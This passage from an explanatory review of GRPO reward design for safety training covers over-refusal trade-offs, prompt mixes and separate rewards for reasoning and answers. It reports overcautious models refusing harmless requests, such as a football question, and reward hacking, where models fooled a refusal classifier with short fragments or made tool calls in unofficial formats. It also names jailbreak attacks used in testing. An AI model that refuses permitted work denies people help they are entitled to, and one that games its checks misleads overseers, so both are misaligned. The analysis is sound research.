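When the reward counted only safety, the model learned to refuse almost everything in the test. With the hybrid reward, the model was much safer than the original and refused slightly less often.

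The measured safety gap between the hybrid and safety-only models depends on the judge. In direct mode, the hybrid model scored 1.9 points lower with WildGuard as the judge, but 13.2 points lower with Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model. The two judges' ratings match almost perfectly for the safety-only model, probably because refusals are easy to classify. The hybrid model replies to harmful requests without refusing them, and the judges' safety ratings of those replies often differ.

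The increase in refusals barely affected results on general tests. On Arena-Hard, where a judge compares models' answers to general requests, the safety-only model's win rate fell by only one or two points. A model that refused 95% of those requests would have won almost no comparisons, so the refusals must have been mostly confined to prompts resembling the training data. The hybrid reward raised the Arena-Hard win rate but slightly lowered scores on other tests. With thinking, accuracy on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, fell from 55.9% to 51.2%, compared with 53.1% for the safety-only reward. On the AIME 2025 mathematics exam, it fell from 65.6% to 63.5%.

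The refusal rates are a limited measure of over-refusal because the test set has 2,000 harmful prompts and only 210 benign ones. If the rates cover all 2,210, the safety-only model in direct mode must have over-refused, since even if it refused every harmful prompt, it also refused at least 134 benign ones. The hybrid model's 5.3% is about 117 refusals, but any number of those could have been of benign prompts, so its over-refusal rate could be anywhere from zero to above 50%.

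### Ranking outcomes instead of weighting them

As long as H stays above −5, the caps of −10 and −5 give every unsafe answer a score of exactly −10 and every refusal exactly −5. An unsafe answer therefore always ranks below a refusal, and a refusal ranks below any safe answer. In a weighted sum, high helpfulness can offset an unsafe answer's low safety score.

The caps can still be translated into the ratio k = (helpfulness weight + refusal penalty) / safety weight from the three-answer model. If safe help scores H, then

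k = (H + 5) / (H + 10)

This is 0.5 when H is 0 and 0.67 when H is 5, and it never reaches 1. By the earlier calculation, GRPO reinforces refusals when k is less than the share of the policy's other answers that are unsafe. At H = 0, the hybrid reward would therefore encourage refusals while more than half of those answers were unsafe and discourage them once fewer than half were. That would fit a model that became safer without refusing more, but the team didn't report the reward scores needed to check this.

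A drawback is that the caps erase differences between refusals. A reply that gives a reason for refusing and suggests where to get help scores −5, the same as "I can't help with that", unless the classifier labels it a non-refusal. A group of eight refusals therefore has zero reward variance.

The hybrid reward also changes two things at once, the helpfulness score and the lower reward for refusals, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. *AlphaAlign* (2025) removed only the helpfulness reward from its formula and reports that this reward was crucial for preserving general ability and did not compromise safety. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B's over-refusal rate on XSTest fell from 14.4% to 1.2% after the addition of two components meant to preserve usefulness. This drop is the combined effect of both components.

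### Penalties that depend on the prompt

Qwen's hybrid reward penalizes refusing to write a burglary guide as much as refusing to explain how a lock works. Developers who know which prompts are harmless can limit the penalty to those. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried this in *InvThink* on models trained to list possible harms before answering. They trained Qwen3-8B first on examples and then with GRPO, using groups of four answers. The basic reward was 1 minus the highest risk score that a moderation classifier gave the answer in any harm category, so it did not reward helpfulness. A second version subtracted 0.3 whenever the model refused a prompt that a safety judge labeled safe.

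The penalty reduced refusals of XSTest's safe prompts from 36.1% to 32.0% and refusals of its unsafe prompts from 92.7% to 92.0%. Kim and colleagues call the improvement modest. They tried only one penalty, but a larger one might not have done much more, because its size cancels out in groups with only two distinct scores and it has no effect when all four answers are refusals.

Groups containing only refusals may have been common. In a separate experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, imitation training on refusals alone produced a model that refused 98% of XSTest's safe prompts. At that rate, 92% of groups of four would contain only refusals. Kim and colleagues don't report Qwen3-8B's refusal rate before GRPO, so it may have been lower. The penalty also relies on the judge to identify safe prompts, and the judge is most likely to misclassify borderline ones.

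Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, also set the reward by the type of prompt. Their models can call a tool to look up safety rules when a request seems doubtful. The training set labels each prompt as harmful or sensitive, where "sensitive" means harmless but alarming, much like a borderline prompt. Leaving aside deductions for formatting and misuse of the tool, the rewards are:

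| Prompt | Refusal | Safe help | Unsafe help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Sensitive | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

On sensitive prompts, a safe answer earns 0.5 and compliance earns another 1.0. Even if the grader wrongly marks a helpful answer unsafe, it scores twice as much as a refusal. In the three-answer model, k is 2, so no rate of such errors makes refusal the higher-scoring choice. But this protection against grader errors depends on correct prompt labels. If a harmful prompt were labelled as sensitive, the formula would reward unsafe help over refusal.

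Wang and colleagues first trained Qwen3 models by imitation and then by reward, using two harmful prompts for every five sensitive ones. The figures below are averages over five safety tests and five over-refusal tests:

| Model | Safe answers: original, after imitation, after reward training | Over-refusal: original, after imitation, after reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65.7%, 96.0%, 98.9% | 6.0%, 16.3%, 6.0% |
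| Qwen3-8B | 68.9%, 97.2%, 99.0% | 5.1%, 15.0%, 4.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 73.8%, 97.6%, 98.6% | 5.9%, 17.0%, 5.8% |

Imitation accounted for most of the gain in safety but roughly tripled over-refusal. Reward training then reversed the increase in over-refusal. Models trained only by reward, without imitation or the lookup tool, scored more than ten points lower on safety at all three sizes.

The averages also combine tests with different results. On the hard subset of OR-Bench, the 4-billion-parameter model refused 19.8% of prompts originally, 47.2% after imitation and 6.0% after reward training. On XSTest, it refused 3.2%, then 13.6%, then 7.6%, so its final rate was still more than double the original. The sensitive training prompts came from OR-Bench, so the model improved most on prompts like those it had trained on. Qwen3Guard supplied the safety and compliance scores during training and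 also judged the test answers, which may make the results look better than they are.

#### A penalty of 0.1

In the same study, Wang and colleagues noticed that GRPO made the 4-billion-parameter model look up the safety rules more and more often. They hoped to limit this to cases where it was necessary, so they subtracted 0.1 from the reward whenever the model used the lookup tool to answer a sensitive prompt. Even this small penalty made the model stop looking up the rules on sensitive prompts altogether in fewer than 50 training steps.

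GRPO's division by the standard deviation can explain this. If all eight answers to a sensitive prompt are safe and helpful, only their use of the tool varies, so a penalty of 0.1 gives the same advantages as a penalty of 1.

The penalty didn't reduce over-refusal either. Over-refusal rose from 4.4% to 5.5%, and general reasoning scores fell from 76.5% to 74.5%. The team's preferred solution leaves the reward unchanged and multiplies each advantage by a factor that is larger for the rarer choice within the group (using the tool or not using it). This kept lookups below plain GRPO's level and raised the reasoning score to 79.1%, but over-refusal was 6.0%, the highest of the three methods.

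### The same reward on different models

*An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* compares four rewards for *unlearning*, which means training a model to stop revealing something it knows. One of the rewards encourages refusal outright. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes to stop revealing facts about ten famous people, including Tony Blair and Vincent van Gogh. They wanted the models to answer questions about these people with useful information on a related general topic, without revealing those facts. Such an answer corresponds roughly to safe help, and leaking the facts corresponds to unsafe help.

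The four rewards were:

- *Word filter*: 1 if the answer contains no phrase from a list of forbidden ones, and 0 otherwise.
- *Word filter with a bonus for not refusing*: 0.4F + 0.6NF, where F is the word-filter score and N is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the answer is not a refusal.
- *Rubric*: 0 for a refusal. A language model scores every other answer between 0 and 1, giving full marks only to useful answers on a related topic that leak nothing.
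- *Refusal*: the classifier's estimate of the probability that the answer is a refusal.

Under the second formula, any answer containing a forbidden phrase earns 0. Without such a phrase, a clear refusal earns about 0.4 and a real answer earns about 1. The table gives median results for the smallest and largest models on prompts not used in training. A separate judge assigned the labels, and an answer can have several.

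| Reward | 0.5 billion parameters: refuses or avoids the topic, leaks, gives useful general information | 7 billion parameters: same measures |
|---|---|---|
| Word filter | 98.3%, 2.5%, 5.8% | 18.3%, 50.0%, 95.8% |
| Word filter with bonus | 20.0%, 57.5%, 90.8% | 45.8%, 36.7%, 97.5% |
| Rubric | 70.8%, 0.8%, 98.3% | 77.5%, 1.7%, 98.3% |
| Refusal | 100%, 0%, 0% | 95.0%, 6.7%, 9.2% |

The word filter doesn't check for refusals, but the smallest model learned to refuse nearly every time because refusing reliably avoids the forbidden phrases. The largest model kept answering and leaked the facts in other words. Adding the bonus for not refusing therefore had opposite effects on the two models. Refusal and avoidance fell by 78 points in the smallest model and leaks rose by 55, while in the largest, refusal and avoidance rose by 27 points and leaks fell by 13. A developer who had tested the bonus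 only on the smallest model would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the largest. However, the results varied widely between the ten people, and each combination had only one training run, so the reversal needs repeating.

The rubric was the only reward that consistently produced useful answers with few leaks. Its high figures for refusal and avoidance are less worrying than they look, because the label also covers steering away from the person, which the rubric rewards. The other rewards had obvious loopholes. Some models trained with the bonus produced general statements about AI policy that the separate judge counted as refusals but the classifier did not. Some of the largest models trained to refuse learned to write short fragments that the classifier misclassified as refusals.

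All these figures come from models that had first practiced answering on neighboring topics. The researchers stopped the practice once more than 10% of sampled answers earned full marks under the rubric. Without this practice, the rubric reward produced usable learning for five of the ten people at the smallest size, two at 1.5 billion parameters, one at 3 billion and none at 7 billion. The larger models almost always gave the facts, so most groups contained no better answer to reinforce. In pilot runs with the word filter, raising the group size from 8 to 16 and then 32 did not solve this problem. The practice also gave the rubric an advantage over the other rewards, because it taught the behavior that the rubric favors.

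#### Agents that can refuse

Starting points matter in the same way for *agents*, models that use tools such as email or file systems to carry out tasks. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, gave agents a refusal tool that ends the task and states a reason, then used GRPO to train three models on a mixture of harmful, harmless and ambiguous tasks. Each model attempts a task four times, and a judge model compares the attempts in pairs and picks the safer and more appropriate one. An attempt gets 1 point for each win and half a point for each tie, up to 3. It can get up to 2 more points for correct formatting, and it loses points for turns longer than 400 tokens.

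This reward has no separate weight for refusing, so the judge decides when a refusal is appropriate. On AgentHarm, a test that pairs harmful tasks with similar harmless ones, the effects differed sharply:

| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks, before and after | Refusals of harmless tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74%, 87% | 13%, 15% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 86%, 89% | 13%, 23% |
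| Phi-4 | 94%, 88% | 43%, 19% |

Qwen2.5-7B became safer with little downside. Phi-4, which had refused far too much, became more useful but less safe. On another test, attacks that insert malicious instructions into the user's prompt succeeded against Phi-4 28% of the time, up from 19%. Rewards that favor compliance can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests as well as fewer harmless ones.

Agarwal and colleagues say the method corrects each model's main weakness. That fits Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4 better than Qwen3-4B-Thinking, whose refusals of harmless tasks rose by ten points while its refusals of harmful ones rose by three. Its main gain was in another test, where its completion rate on harmless tasks rose from 44% to 85%.

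The team also compared its pairwise reward with one in which the judge scores each attempt separately. Qwen2.5-7B refused 87% of harmful tasks with pairwise comparison, against 79% with separate scores, and did better on the harmless tasks it did not refuse. The team's explanation is that a separate score doesn't reflect when an agent stops. An agent that follows a malicious instruction for several steps before giving up may score about the same as one that refuses at once, but a direct comparison shows which is safer.

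Pairwise comparison discards the size of a difference, much as Qwen's caps do. If the judge ranks four attempts without ties, they get 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 before the formatting and length terms. The gaps are the same whether the best attempt is far safer than the next or barely safer. If all four attempts wrongly refuse a harmless task, the judge may still prefer one refusal to another, and GRPO would then reinforce the preferred refusal.

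Other agent rewards rely less on a judge. *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (Sha, Tian and colleagues, 2025) specifies the correct action for each type of request. The agent must carry out harmless requests without asking for confirmation, refuse malicious ones, and ask the user about sensitive ones before acting on the reply. The reward multiplies several checks that are each 0 or 1, so there are no weights to balance. For malicious requests, the reward at first checked only that the agent made no tool call in the official format, and agents still tried to make calls in other ways. The team then trained a classifier to check for an actual refusal. The study uses a different policy-gradient method that standardises rewards over the batch, so it isn't direct evidence about GRPO. However, its reward includes a third option besides refusing and complying, asking for confirmation,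 which most rewards for chat models lack.

### Equal weights and untested ranges

In March 2025, Li and colleagues at HydroX AI published one of the earliest studies to use GRPO for safety, and its results are easy to overinterpret. They argued that GRPO works as long as the reward model ranks answers correctly. Their reward adds scores for politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety, each with a weight of 1. They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes, and all four scores rose at every size. For the 7-billion-parameter model, safety rose from 0.62 to 0.82 and actionability from 0.67 to 0.74. They conclude from these gains that training did not make the models refuse valid requests too often.

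The experiment can't support that conclusion. All 7,000 prompts, including the 1,000 kept for testing, were attempts to provoke bad behavior, so the experiment didn't test whether the models refuse ordinary requests. The reward model used in training also produced the test scores, so a policy that had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes would appear to have improved. In an independent check, three people compared answers to 100 prompts without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the trained model 72% of the time and the original 10%. This supports the claim that people liked the new answers better, but these prompts also came from the test set, so none were ordinary requests.

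In one published example, the prompt asks how a secret agent might get past facial recognition. The original model gives a general account of known weaknesses and how to fix them, while the trained model declines and offers to discuss security principles. Li and colleagues count this as an improvement. It would be an over-refusal under a developer's policy that allows general discussion of security, but the reward has no term that could distinguish an over-refusal from an appropriate refusal. Li and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for refusing safe requests.

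Li and colleagues also trained a new reward model to predict a single score instead of four. With the single score, the smallest model's safety was 0.72 instead of 0.70, but its meaningfulness was 0.02 lower and it refused slightly too often. They take this as evidence that separate scores preserve a better balance. But the single score was the average of the same four ratings, so with equal weights, two perfect reward models would give identical rewards. The difference must therefore come from the reward models' errors or from chance variation between runs. The experiment doesn't test the weights, which Li and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary. They had planned to raise the safety weight if the trained model failed on a set of very sensitive prompts, but it passed, so they left the weights unchanged.

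Most of the other studies compare two formulas. Qwen either includes helpfulness and refusals or leaves both out, Kim and colleagues use a refusal penalty of 0 or 0.3, and Agarwal and colleagues change how the judge compares answers. The unlearning study has four rewards, but they differ in kind rather than degree. Such comparisons can show that a change matters, but not how large a change a developer needs. The calculation for GRPO predicts wide ranges where changing a weight does almost nothing, separated by points where the direction of training reverses, so two settings can easily fall within the same range. In the mathematics experiments with GDPO, for example, reducing the weight on short answers had little effect until the weight reached a quarter of its original value.

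Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety*, did vary a weight over a range. They trained models to handle conversations that include images and in which a user reveals a harmful purpose gradually. For a conversation with several turns, the reward is

r = Σₜ αₜ · (β · helpfulnessₜ + safetyₜ)

where β is the weight on helpfulness and αₜ is larger for turns where the safety of the eight sampled answers varies most, particularly if their average safety is low. The team tried β at 0, 0.1, 1, 10 and infinity, which runs from rewarding safety alone to rewarding helpfulness alone. They found that too much weight on helpfulness undermined safety, and used 0.1 in their main experiments.

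If the two scores have similar scales, β equals the ratio k when there is no refusal penalty. In the earlier example group, GRPO discourages both refusals and unsafe help when k is between 0.5 and 1.5. Zhu and colleagues tried only one value in that range, β = 1, and their next lower value was 0.1. Their models were first trained to imitate about 500 examples, roughly 60% of them refusals, so a different starting model might need a different weight.

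## Experiments that change the prompts or reward parts of a response separately

A developer can also shift the balance between refusing and helping without touching the reward weights, by changing which prompts the model trains on. This works even when each prompt has only one reward, for example safety on harmful prompts and helpfulness on harmless ones. The average update is then

(harmful share) × (average update from harmful prompts) + (harmless share) × (average update from harmless prompts)

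so the shares act as weights. Under GRPO they are more dependable than the scale of the rewards. Multiplying the safety reward by ten leaves every advantage unchanged, but going from 10% harmful prompts to 90% makes the ratio of harmful to harmless prompts 81 times as large.

A simple calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose training can only make the policy more or less inclined to refuse in general, so that it multiplies the odds of refusing by the same factor on every prompt. Suppose too that with an even mix the policy refuses 90% of harmful prompts and 10% of harmless ones. With rewards of 0 and 1 and very large groups, each prompt pushes on this general tendency in proportion to its group's standard deviation. Training settles where the pushes from harmful and harmless prompts cancel:

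| Harmful share of prompts | Refusals of harmful prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 75% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% |
| 70% | 96.4% | 25% |
| 90% | 100% | 100% |

When 70% of the prompts are harmful, for example, the standard deviations are 0.186 for harmful prompts and 0.433 for harmless ones, and the pushes cancel because 0.7 × 0.186 ≈ 0.3 × 0.433. At 90% they never cancel, because the push from a harmless prompt can't be nine times as strong as the push from a harmful one, and the policy drifts towards refusing everything.

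A real policy can also learn to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, so that it refuses more of the harmful ones and fewer of the harmless ones. Changing the mix of prompts may therefore improve one refusal rate and worsen the other, or improve both.

Zero-variance groups drop out, so a prompt type's share of the dataset also differs somewhat from its share of the groups that contribute to the reward signal. If a dataset has 100 harmful prompts that the policy refuses 99% of the time and 100 borderline prompts that it refuses 20% of the time, groups of eight will contain both refusals and answers for only about 8 of the harmful prompts, compared with about 83 of the borderline ones.

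### Training on different shares of harmful prompts

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) varied the share of harmful prompts used in training in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*. Their method, TARS, trains a small model to reason about a request before answering it. They first briefly trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to imitate about 3,600 examples of reasoning and answers from the larger model DeepSeek-R1. They then ran GRPO with eight answers per prompt on 2,000 prompts, of which 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% were harmful. Half of the harmless prompts were ordinary requests and half were borderline ones from the easier part of OR-Bench.

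For harmful prompts, a moderation classifier scores the final answer for several kinds of harm. The reward is 1 if the highest score is below 0.1, and otherwise 1 minus that score. For harmless prompts, a general preference model gives a helpfulness reward between 0 and 1. Badly formatted responses get 0 in both cases.

With a weighted sum, a safety classifier that mistakes harmless answers for harmful ones can teach the model to refuse harmless prompts. This design avoids that problem because the classifier doesn't score answers to harmless prompts, but it relies on correct prompt labels. It also makes zero-variance groups likely on harmful prompts, since eight clearly safe answers all get exactly 1, while helpfulness scores almost always differ slightly. The effective weight therefore probably shifts towards harmless prompts as the model becomes safer.

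The team measured safety on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, using four kinds of *jailbreak* (a prompt altered to get around a model's safeguards). They measured compliance on XSTest's safe prompts. The results formed a trade-off curve, with the 10% model the most compliant and the 90% model the least. Raising the share of harmful prompts in training made models resist more attacks, refuse more harmless prompts and reason more briefly.

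#### Only harmful prompts

When the team trained on harmful prompts alone, the reward soon reached its maximum and the responses became much shorter. A refusal, an irrelevant remark and a blank reply can all earn the maximum reward on a harmful prompt, so the model had no incentive to keep reasoning. One such model, asked how to shoot a goal in football, declined to explain, citing the risk of injuring other players. Another model, whose imitation examples had included some with empty reasoning, skipped the reasoning and said it couldn't help. The model trained on an even mix answered the football question at length.

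Qwen's safety-only reward also led the model to refuse nearly all of the test prompts. GRPO's division by answer length, which favors short refusals, may contribute to such widespread refusal, but neither team tested this.

Kim and colleagues also scored responses to the harmful prompts with the general preference model. The resulting models were close to the same trade-off curve as those trained on mixed prompts, but covered less of it. In this experiment, changing the reward and changing the prompts were therefore partly interchangeable, but changing the prompt mix gave the developer a wider choice of outcomes.

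#### Borderline prompts

Adding borderline prompts reduced refusals on XSTest while keeping safety about the same. It raised the whole curve, including the points for models trained on 50%, 70% and 90% harmful prompts, whereas the share of harmful prompts mostly determined where a model fell on the curve.

This may be because GRPO compares responses to the same prompt. A policy rarely refuses a question about souvenirs at a local market, so training on that prompt has no refusals to discourage. A borderline prompt is more likely to produce both refusals and answers. XSTest's prompts differ from the OR-Bench prompts used in training, so the model learned something more general than which training questions to answer.

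*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) later used the same approach, training Mistral and Qwen models on 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 from OR-Bench, again with separate rewards. The helpfulness reward on the OR-Bench prompts rose slightly, which the paper presents as a sign that the models avoided over-refusal. A count of refusals would be stronger evidence, because the average reward can rise even if a model always refuses a few of the prompts.

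The opposite extreme is to use no safety prompts. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO on general prompts alone with GRPO on a mixture that included safety prompts and rewards. Training without safety prompts left base models substantially less safe than training with them. The gap was smaller for models that had first trained on about 200 million tokens of text, much of it reasoning about both harmful and ordinary requests. The number of safety prompts a developer needs therefore depends on what the model has already learned.

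#### The comparison with supervised training

Kim and colleagues compared TARS with three other methods, using the same prompts and a similar amount of computation. The first was supervised training, in which the model imitated eight DeepSeek-R1 responses per prompt. The second was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The third was GRPO without any reasoning before the answer. TARS had the best trade-off curve of the four.

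Changing the harmful share had little effect on the safety of models trained by imitation or DPO. Imitating only the best eight of sixteen responses didn't close the gap with TARS, nor did training for longer on a different set of harmful prompts. The team also tested the models trained on an even mix against PAIR, which rewrites a harmful request over several attempts. Among responses with properly formatted reasoning, TARS resisted the attack 94.5% of the time and the supervised model 73.0%.

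The team's explanation is that imitation fits the training prompts too closely, while reward training lets the model explore different responses. However, Bianchi and colleagues found that the number of safety examples mattered a great deal in imitation training. The results may differ because the team's starting model had already imitated responses to 1,000 harmful prompts. Reward training was also not always better. Against GCG, an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to the prompt, supervised training with reasoning was safer than GRPO without reasoning.

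More intensive imitation training before GRPO, with a higher learning rate and twice as many passes through the examples, produced a narrower and worse trade-off curve. The more lightly trained model gave more varied answers, which GRPO needs.

Carnegie Mellon University's *TARS* project page offers some evidence that the model learned to tell harmful prompts from safe ones. The researchers reduced each model's internal representations of GCG attacks and XSTest's safe prompts to two dimensions. The margin between the two groups was 2.21 for TARS, 1.03 for supervised training and 0.88 for GRPO without reasoning. But GCG attacks end in odd strings of characters, so a model could separate them from ordinary questions by those strings rather than by whether the request is harmful.

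### Separate rewards for the reasoning and the answer

TARS gives every token of a response the same advantage, including the reasoning before the answer. In June 2026, Kim and Kumar proposed SEAR, which scores the reasoning and the answer separately. They argue that the reasoning of safety-trained models often just justifies a decision the model would have made anyway. They wanted the model to consider what a harmful reading of a request would involve before settling on an answer, so that it could recognise requests with no harmful purpose.

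On harmful prompts, SEAR rewards reasoning that explores the harmful reading, up to a cap, and separately rewards a safe final answer. On harmless prompts, it rewards only helpfulness. Kim and Kumar started from TARS's lightly trained 1.5-billion-parameter model and used equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, with eight responses to each.

They first added the two rewards together and applied the total to the whole response. The answers soon became safe, but the reasoning reward kept rising well past the point where it was useful. The reasoning on harmless prompts also changed, and the answers to those prompts became less helpful. GRPO's formula predicts this, since only the reasoning reward affects the advantages once all eight answers are equally safe.

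Next, they left out responses whose answers already had the highest safety score. This had the opposite effect, reducing exploration in the reasoning. In the starting model, cautious reasoning and safe answers usually occurred together, so training on the remaining responses encouraged both.

The underlying difficulty is that a single advantage can't encourage one part of a response and discourage another. Suppose a group has four responses, each scoring 0 or 1 for exploration in its reasoning and 0 or 1 for the safety of its answer:

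| Reasoning score, answer score | One combined reward: advantage of every token | Separate rewards: advantage of reasoning, advantage of answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | +1.73 | +1.00, +0.58 |
| 1, 0 | −0.58 | +1.00, −1.73 |
| 0, 1 | −0.58 | −1.00, +0.58 |
| 0, 1 | −0.58 | −1.00, +0.58 |

The combined reward discourages the safe answers in the last two rows as strongly as the unsafe answer in the second row. With separate rewards, training encourages every safe answer, regardless of the reasoning before it. SEAR calculates the mean and standard deviation separately for the reasoning and the answer, and gives each token the advantage of its own part. It also updates only on responses whose answer advantage is not zero, which prevents the reasoning reward from dominating training when all the answers are equally safe.

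GDPO also standardises scores separately, but it then adds them, so every token in a response still gets the same advantage. In this example, the safe answers in the last two rows would get −0.42 before GDPO's batch step. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* compared GDPO and GRPO directly on Qwen3-8B and found little difference. With GDPO, 28.7% of the model's responses on HarmBench were harmful and it refused 1.6% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 27.7% and 2.0% with GRPO.

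Kim and Kumar combined safety and compliance into one score. Safety was the average rate of resisting PAIR and GCG attacks, and compliance was the average rate of answering harmless prompts from XSTest and two other tests. They also tested how safe the final answer was when they replaced the beginning of the model's reasoning with harmful text:

| Reward on harmful prompts | Combined score | Answer safety after replaced reasoning, two tests |
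|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.892 | 0.869, 0.769 |
| Reasoning and answer, one combined reward | 0.910 | 0.894, 0.798 |
| Reasoning and answer, separate rewards | 0.930 | 0.901, 0.815 |

The combined reward failed to control the reasoning during training, but the finished model still scored higher than the one trained on answers alone. About half of SEAR's gain in the combined score therefore came from adding the reasoning reward, and the other half came from applying it separately. When the researchers replaced the start of the reasoning, applying the reward separately added less (0.007 on one test and 0.017 on the other).

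The combined score is a quadratic mean, √((safety² + compliance²)/2), which is a poor measure of balance. A model that refuses everything scores 0.71, because its safety is 1 and its compliance is 0. A score of 0.930 could mean 93% on both measures or 99% on one and about 87% on the other, so the score alone can't show how much over-refusal fell.

Kim and Kumar also report no measure of chance variation for the differences of about 0.02. For each of the three rewards, they trained four models and averaged the parameters into one final model. Averaging makes the comparison fairer, since competing rewards can make results fluctuate between runs, but it leaves one score per method instead of a range.

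The scores for SEAR cover only the final answer, but the reasoning may, by design, contain harmful material. A developer who shows the reasoning to users would have to deal with that. Qwen's rewards, in contrast, required both the reasoning and the answer to be safe.

### Supervised examples when no answer refuses

Changing the prompt mix or rewarding parts of a response separately cannot reinforce a refusal that the policy never produces. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests reworded to get past its safeguards. Their reward was 0 for complying and between 0.55 and 1 for refusing, depending on the quality of the refusal. The model at first complied with essentially all the reworded requests, so most groups of six responses contained no refusal, and every advantage in those groups was zero.

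GRPO raised the refusal rate on these requests from 0% to 48%. Some of the gain may have come from rare refusals, since a policy that refuses 2% of the time produces at least one refusal in 11% of groups of six responses. Some may have carried over from another 800 harmful prompts that the model already refused. Those prompts could still have provided a training signal, because the reward gives different scores to refusals of different quality and GRPO magnifies even small differences. Markasserithodi and colleagues, however, say that those prompts, too, gave almost no signal.

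To make refusals consistent, the team sampled many more answers to each reworded request and kept the best refusal. If none of the answers was a refusal, another language model wrote one. The team then trained the model further to imitate these refusals, its own refusals of plainly worded requests, and helpful answers to ordinary prompts, which were included to prevent over-refusal.

They did so only for similar prompts. The finished model refused none of 100 held-out ordinary requests, but it answered only 44.4% of XSTest's safe prompts. It answered 96% of those about public figures' privacy and 8% of those set in games or fiction. TARS had used borderline prompts for this purpose, while CHASE's harmless examples were ordinary instructions, which gave the model little practice at telling harmful requests from innocent ones that look similar.

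#### Combining the three changes

*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* allows a comparison of supervised examples with separate rewards inside one training method. It reports that, in training on harmful prompts, half of the groups of eight answers contained only unsafe ones. The method adds a safe reference answer to each harmful prompt, and the model learns to imitate it while GRPO compares the model's own answers. Imitating the reference gives the update a direction even when every advantage is zero.

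Two further components preserve helpfulness on harmless prompts. First, the reward is the safety score on harmful prompts, but on harmless ones it is the lower of the safety score and the average of safety, usefulness and honesty. On a harmless prompt, a refusal that scores 1, 0 and 1 gets 0.67, while an answer that scores 0.9 on all three gets 0.9. If only safety counted, the refusal would get the higher reward. Second, a KL penalty keeps the model close to its original behavior on harmless prompts but leaves it free to change on harmful ones.

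These are the results for Qwen3-8B. All the versions also discard the answers in each group whose advantages differ least:

| Added components | Safe answers to harmful prompts during training | Refusals of XSTest's safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 10.2% |
| Reference answers | 49.7% | 14.4% |
| Reference answers and KL penalty | 50.3% | 7.8% |
| Reference answers and rewards by prompt type | 50.3% | 6.6% |
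| KL penalty and rewards by prompt type | 50.4% | 1.6% |
| All three | 50.6% | 1.2% |

On their own, the reference answers doubled the share of safe answers but increased over-refusal. Adding either the rewards or the KL penalty roughly halved that over-refusal, and adding both almost eliminated it. In the fifth row, the model reached the same share of safe answers without supervised examples. But the examples still helped on the final tests, where the average rate of harmful answers and over-refusals was 1.9% with them and 4.7% without.

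Supervised training on refusals alone did much worse. Training Qwen3-8B to imitate direct refusals raised its refusal rate on XSTest's safe prompts from 0.4% to 37.6%, while its rate of harmful responses on HarmBench fell only from 35.1% to 24.4%.

### From small models to larger ones

The causes of these results don't depend on model size. Eight identical rewards produce zero advantages whether a model has 1.5 billion parameters or a hundred times as many, and a single combined advantage doesn't separate the good parts of a response from the bad at either size. A small experiment can therefore reveal a fault in the training signal. But it is a poor guide to the best share of harmful prompts or the size of an effect, because these depend on how often the starting model already refuses and how well it distinguishes similar requests.

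In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, the effect of plain GRPO on refusals of safe prompts depended heavily on the starting model. Before training, each of four models refused at most 1.2% of XSTest's safe prompts. Afterwards, the rates were 0.8% for Qwen3-4B, 2.0% for Qwen3-8B, and 6.4% and 25.6% for DeepSeek models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The last three models are nearly the same size, so size can't explain the differences among them. With all the added components, the rates were between 0.4% and 1.2% on all four models, and the safety gains held for Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

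There is less evidence for TARS and SEAR at larger sizes. In Kim and Kumar's tests, a 7-billion-parameter TARS model scored 0.909. Their 1.5-billion-parameter models scored 0.892 with a reproduction of TARS's answer-only reward and 0.930 with SEAR. They trained SEAR only at the smaller size, so its advantage might shrink in a model that already separates harmful from borderline requests well. Such models still have room to improve. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 501-billion-parameter model that refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones.

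## Experiments on declining for lack of knowledge

*Declining* means saying "I don't know" because the model lacks the answer, whereas a model may refuse a request it could easily fulfill because the answer would do harm. In both cases, the model can take a fairly certain reward during training for not answering, or answer and risk a penalty. But a grader can check a factual or mathematical answer against a key, while people can disagree about whether an answer is harmful. Researchers can therefore calculate which reward should stop a model from guessing, and then test the prediction.

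### When a guess pays

Suppose a correct answer earns c, declining earns a and a wrong answer earns w. If the model has a chance p of being right, answering earns pc + (1 − p)w on average. This is more than a when

p > (a − w) / (c − w)

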